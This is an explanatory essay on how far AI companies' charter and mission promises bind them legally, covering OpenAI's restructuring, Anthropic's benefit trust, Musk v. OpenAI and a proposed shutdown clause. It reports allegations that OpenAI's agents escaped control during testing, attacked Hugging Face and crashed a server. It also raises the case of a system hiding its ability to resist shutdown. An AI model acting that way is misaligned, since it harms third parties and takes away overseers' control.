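Anthropic's promise has changed less. Willison (2026) compared the versions and found that the 2021 certificate committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later certificates say "for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's promise is more ambitious and harder for any one company to fulfil, because OpenAI promises to *ensure* a result, whoever builds the AGI, while Anthropic promises to build AI with a certain aim.

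### How each kind of document binds

A promise on a web page binds a company least. The company can rewrite the page at any time, and people can usually sue only if the company deceived them in violation of another law, such as consumer-protection or securities law. Google's 2018 AI principles, for example, listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons, but Google deleted the list in February 2025.

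The directors of a non-profit must use its property for its charitable purpose, and they can't keep the profits. If they turn it into an ordinary company, its assets must still serve that purpose.

A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. The certificate binds the directors, but the public can't sue them for getting the balance wrong.

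OpenAI now has two certificates of incorporation, one for the OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group. The Foundation is the original non-profit, and it controls the Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The table compares the promises in these two certificates with those in three others.

| Promise | Document | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
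| OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | Web page | OpenAI, though it has agreed to publish the Charter | Probably nobody |
| OpenAI Foundation's mission | Non-profit certificate | The Foundation's board, supervised by state attorneys general | Attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group's mission | Public benefit corporation's certificate | Its board and shareholders, with the Foundation's approval | Large shareholders, including the Foundation |
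| Anthropic's "long term benefit of humanity" | Public benefit corporation's certificate | Its board and shareholders | Shareholders above a minimum holding |
| Google DeepMind's mission to "benefit humanity" | Web page | Google | Probably nobody |

### Companies without a charter commitment

Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, the same spring Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI is now part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation. Nothing suggests that giving up the status changed what xAI built, which could mean that Musk's aims had not changed or that the status had never constrained him.

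After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give it some independence, which would have been a stronger commitment than its mission page. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without such a structure. The laboratory therefore remains part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

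Meta and Microsoft have no charter commitment to humanity. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and that November Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own AI development, called for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control. Suleyman's promise addresses control more directly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's certificate of incorporation does, but Microsoft can drop it without anyone's approval.

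Directors of an ordinary corporation can refuse to build something dangerous, because a disaster would hurt shareholders too, but they have less freedom to put humanity first when that would cost the company money. In a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware court held that directors who choose the for-profit form can't openly run the company for the public at its shareholders' expense. A Meta shareholder later argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to the rest of the economy, since most shareholders also own other companies. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the same court dismissed the claim, holding that directors' duties concern shareholders' interests in that one company.

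### Who can enforce a non-profit's purpose

An attorney general is the main enforcer of a charity's purpose. The beneficiaries of most charities are too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so the state acts for them. OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because it incorporated there, and to California's because it operates and holds assets there. An attorney general can investigate, ask a court to remove directors or recover misused assets, and oppose a restructuring. But attorneys general are politicians with small charity departments, and usually nobody can force them to act.

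Donors have much weaker rights, because money they give to a charity is no longer theirs. Courts generally let them sue only if they attached conditions to the gift or kept some legal interest in it. A donor who gives $1 million "for research on AI safety" under a written agreement may be able to stop the charity from spending it on advertising, but one who gave simply because a web page about humanity inspired them probably can't.

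A private person can also ask California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. The charity's directors can sue too, but this matters little when they all approved the disputed decision.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI put its commercial work into a company that capped investors' profits. The company's operating agreement made the charitable mission the directors' main duty. When OpenAI proposed replacing this company with a public benefit corporation, Not For Private Gain objected that directors would no longer have to put the mission first unless the new certificate required it.

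The attorneys general secured part of what the coalition wanted. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group has the same mission as the non-profit. Its directors may consider only that mission when they make decisions about safety and security, and the agreement expressly rules out considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If a delay would make a model safer but cost $5 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $5 billion, whereas the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the gain in safety.

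The agreement also gives the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the commercial board. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving a change to the commercial company's mission or control.

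An attorney general who is notified of a new mission can't veto it, and one who objected would have to negotiate or go to court within three weeks. The non-profit can veto it, but most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the commercial board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts only two out of eleven who don't. The second, Paul Christiano, was appointed on 9 September 2026, which met a condition of the agreement about six weeks before the deadline.

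The agreement may also have given some legal force to the promise to stop competing. It requires OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to publish the Charter, which it describes as containing "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain (2026) interprets this as a duty to adopt those principles and asks OpenAI to explain how it would carry out the promise. OpenAI could answer that it agreed only to publish the page. Under the agreement, a San Francisco court would decide between these readings in a dispute. Even if the court found a duty to adopt the principles, OpenAI would still judge for itself whether the conditions for the promise had been met.

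On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face, not for breaking OpenAI's mission (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

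Bonta relied on California's unfair-competition law and on *public nuisance*, the rule against interfering with rights the whole community shares. Violations of either are easier to prove than a failure to benefit humanity, which would require him to persuade a judge that the harm from escaping agents outweighed the good that ChatGPT does. To show that OpenAI misled people, he can compare its statements about monitoring with its records.

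The unfair-competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every misleading message that reached a customer. Bonta has also asked for an order changing how OpenAI works and for the profits from the alleged violations, either of which could cost the company much more.

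### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this gives its board "legal latitude". A shareholder will find it hard to sue directors for canceling a profitable model because it seems dangerous.

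The same latitude protects directors who release the model. Delaware treats them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board might read a careful report putting the risk of a catastrophe at 5%, discuss it for a day, and release the model because it expects to cure diseases and earn $50 billion. That decision would be informed, and owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Respected experts' estimates of the danger of AI differ a hundredfold, so the company could surely find a sensible person who would have approved, and the directors would probably win in court.

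Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $2 trillion, listing lowers the threshold from $40 billion to $2 million, so Anthropic became much easier to sue when it listed its shares. A campaign group with a rich donor could now buy a large enough stake. OpenAI Group has not listed, so the 2% threshold still applies. That holding would cost around $15 billion if the Foundation's stake of about a quarter is worth nearly $200 billion, as Not For Private Gain estimates. The Foundation could sue, but it can also simply replace the directors.

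Under Delaware law, directors also don't owe a duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. People injured by an AI model could sue over their injuries under ordinary law, but they couldn't argue that Anthropic's directors had breached a duty to benefit humanity.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and its assessment of that progress. It does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require that. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter because it requires a public report every year.

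Anthropic added another safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Trustees who share that belief might approve a great deal of racing against other AI companies. Under Anthropic's design, large enough majorities of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Still, trustees who choose directors can act before a disaster, while a shareholder's lawsuit would probably take years.

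### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor could hold a non-profit to its mission. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that its founders had taken his money for a charity, then used it to enrich themselves. The jury heard two main claims. Breach of *charitable trust* meant that OpenAI had misused property it held for a charitable purpose, and *unjust enrichment* meant that the defendants had profits they could not fairly keep. Musk also accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of helping with the breach. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial.

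The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to let the trial become about whether AI might kill everyone, and kept evidence about the likelihood of extinction from the jury. This frustrated Musk's side, but the claims were about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a charity and broken its word, which a jury can decide without knowing whether AI is dangerous. Frightening evidence might also have led jurors to punish OpenAI for building AI at all.

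In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. He had filed in August 2024, and the deadline for the charitable-trust claim was three years, so the claim would fail if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. By then OpenAI had created its capped-profit company and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, valued the suit at $150 billion.

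Musk's claim failed because it was late, so the verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its promises. The jury never had to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, which the judge had called a toss-up earlier in the case, or whether OpenAI had broken one. The founders' diaries and emails were relevant to both questions. No one ruled on what OpenAI would have to do to benefit humanity.

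Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when. If he won, the most likely result would be another trial about the founders' promises to him. His defeat doesn't prevent the attorneys general from acting. Bonta, who had declined to join Musk's suit in 2025, signed an agreement with OpenAI that expressly preserves each side's rights in other litigation.

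### Whether benefiting humanity requires human survival

No court could enforce a promise to benefit humanity after AGI had killed everyone, though that outcome would almost certainly break the promise. Before then, the directors would only be taking a risk, and the wording of the mission doesn't limit how much. A board could sincerely believe that ending cancer and poverty was worth a 2% chance of extinction, and that humanity would on average be better off. Anthropic's phrase "long term" could strengthen this argument, because a board could weigh benefits to trillions of people not yet born against the danger to those alive now.

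None of the certificates' promises to benefit humanity mentions human control of AI. A company could therefore say that humanity had benefited even if it built an AI that governed kindly and well but that people could never remove. Altman and Pachocki have written in a post that powerful AI must stay "subject to human control", but neither attorney general can enforce that post as part of the mission. The word "humanity" is also open to interpretation, so a successionist director could count uploaded minds as human.

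In 2025, OpenAI could have defined in its new company's certificate what safe AGI is and what it means to benefit everyone, as Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged. Instead, OpenAI and the attorneys general gave the company the non-profit's existing mission. They had reason to keep the wording identical, since this made it harder for the commercial company to diverge from the charity's mission.

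### A clause that would protect survival and control

A company that wanted to promise more could add an article like this to its certificate of incorporation:

1. In this article, "humanity" means living biological human beings. It does not include AI systems or digital copies of human minds.
2. The corporation has no power to run an AI system that its staff cannot shut down, or to let a company it controls do so. An independent evaluator must test every system each quarter. If a system fails, the corporation must stop running it until the evaluator confirms that staff can shut it down.
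3. The corporation has no power to let an AI system appoint, remove or overrule its directors.
4. The corporation has no power to train an AI system if its directors believe that doing so would raise the chance of humanity's extinction by more than one in a million.
5. Nobody may amend this article without the consent of an independent trust.

The words "has no power" matter most legally, because Delaware companies can limit their own powers in their certificates. If a company goes beyond those limits, any shareholder or Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to stop it. The 2% rule wouldn't apply, and the directors couldn't defend themselves by saying they had balanced the article against profit. Such cases are rare because most certificates allow any lawful business, so nobody can be sure how a judge would treat this one.

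| Provision | What a court could decide | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of humanity | Whether a plan to replace people with uploaded minds preserves humanity | When a person with more and more implants stops being biological |
| Shutdown | Whether the evaluator ran the test, and whether the company stopped after a failure | Whether a system that passed was hiding its ability to resist |
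| Directors | Whether an AI system had a vote or a veto | Whether directors who always follow an AI's advice are still in charge |
| Extinction risk | What the directors believed, if they wrote it down | Whether the true risk was above one in a million |

The fourth provision comes closest to what most people want, but it is the least useful in court. It would encourage directors never to write down an estimate, so a company might replace it with a duty to obtain an estimate from outside experts and publish it. A judge could easily tell whether the company had done that. The shutdown provision is more practical, though a court would depend on the evaluator's skill.

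However well it is written, a charter article binds only the company that adopts it. A leader who fears less careful rivals could object that the article would let them get ahead. The company could address this by having the shutdown rule take effect only once its main competitors had adopted the same rule, but until then it would be running systems it couldn't switch off.

### Whether such promises change conduct

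The best-known evidence comes from a pledge unrelated to AI. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signatories committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined whether the signatories meant it. They asked 173 of the companies who had approved the decision to sign, and 47 of the 48 that replied said the board of directors had not approved it. Because boards normally approve major policy changes, Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives had not expected the statement to change much.

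*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) examined hundreds of documents from the roughly 130 listed US companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Many had updated their governance guidelines since signing, but generally without improving the position of employees or communities, and most still put shareholders first. Directors' pay remained tied to the share price. Shareholders had sent the companies more than 40 proposals about carrying out the statement, and no company accepted that signing it required any change.

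These studies are strong evidence of what companies wrote in their official documents, but weaker evidence of how they behaved. A company could treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines, and several signatories said they had already been serving everyone. Fewer than a third of the companies answered the first survey. The pledge was only a public statement, so it resembles OpenAI's Charter more than a certificate of incorporation.

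Another study by Bebchuk and Tallarita, with Kobi Kastiel, covers directors whose position is closer to that of Anthropic's directors. Many US states have laws that let directors consider employees and communities when they sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under such laws. The directors negotiated good prices for shareholders and often did well for executives, but they seldom won any protection for employees.

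However, Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk (2016) found in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* that these laws led to more patents, and to patents that later inventors cited more often. Because states passed the laws in different years, Flammer and Kacperczyk could compare companies in states that had just passed one with companies elsewhere. Legal language can therefore affect what companies do even when nobody sues. In AI, a law that makes companies more inventive could also lead them to build dangerous systems sooner.

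Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had resisted. Lévesque argues that AI companies, whatever their structure, end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against such a general conclusion, although he didn't say how long the delays were or what they cost.

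The committee's role during the Hugging Face incident is less clear. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. The coalition has asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report what the committee knew and when it has used its powers.
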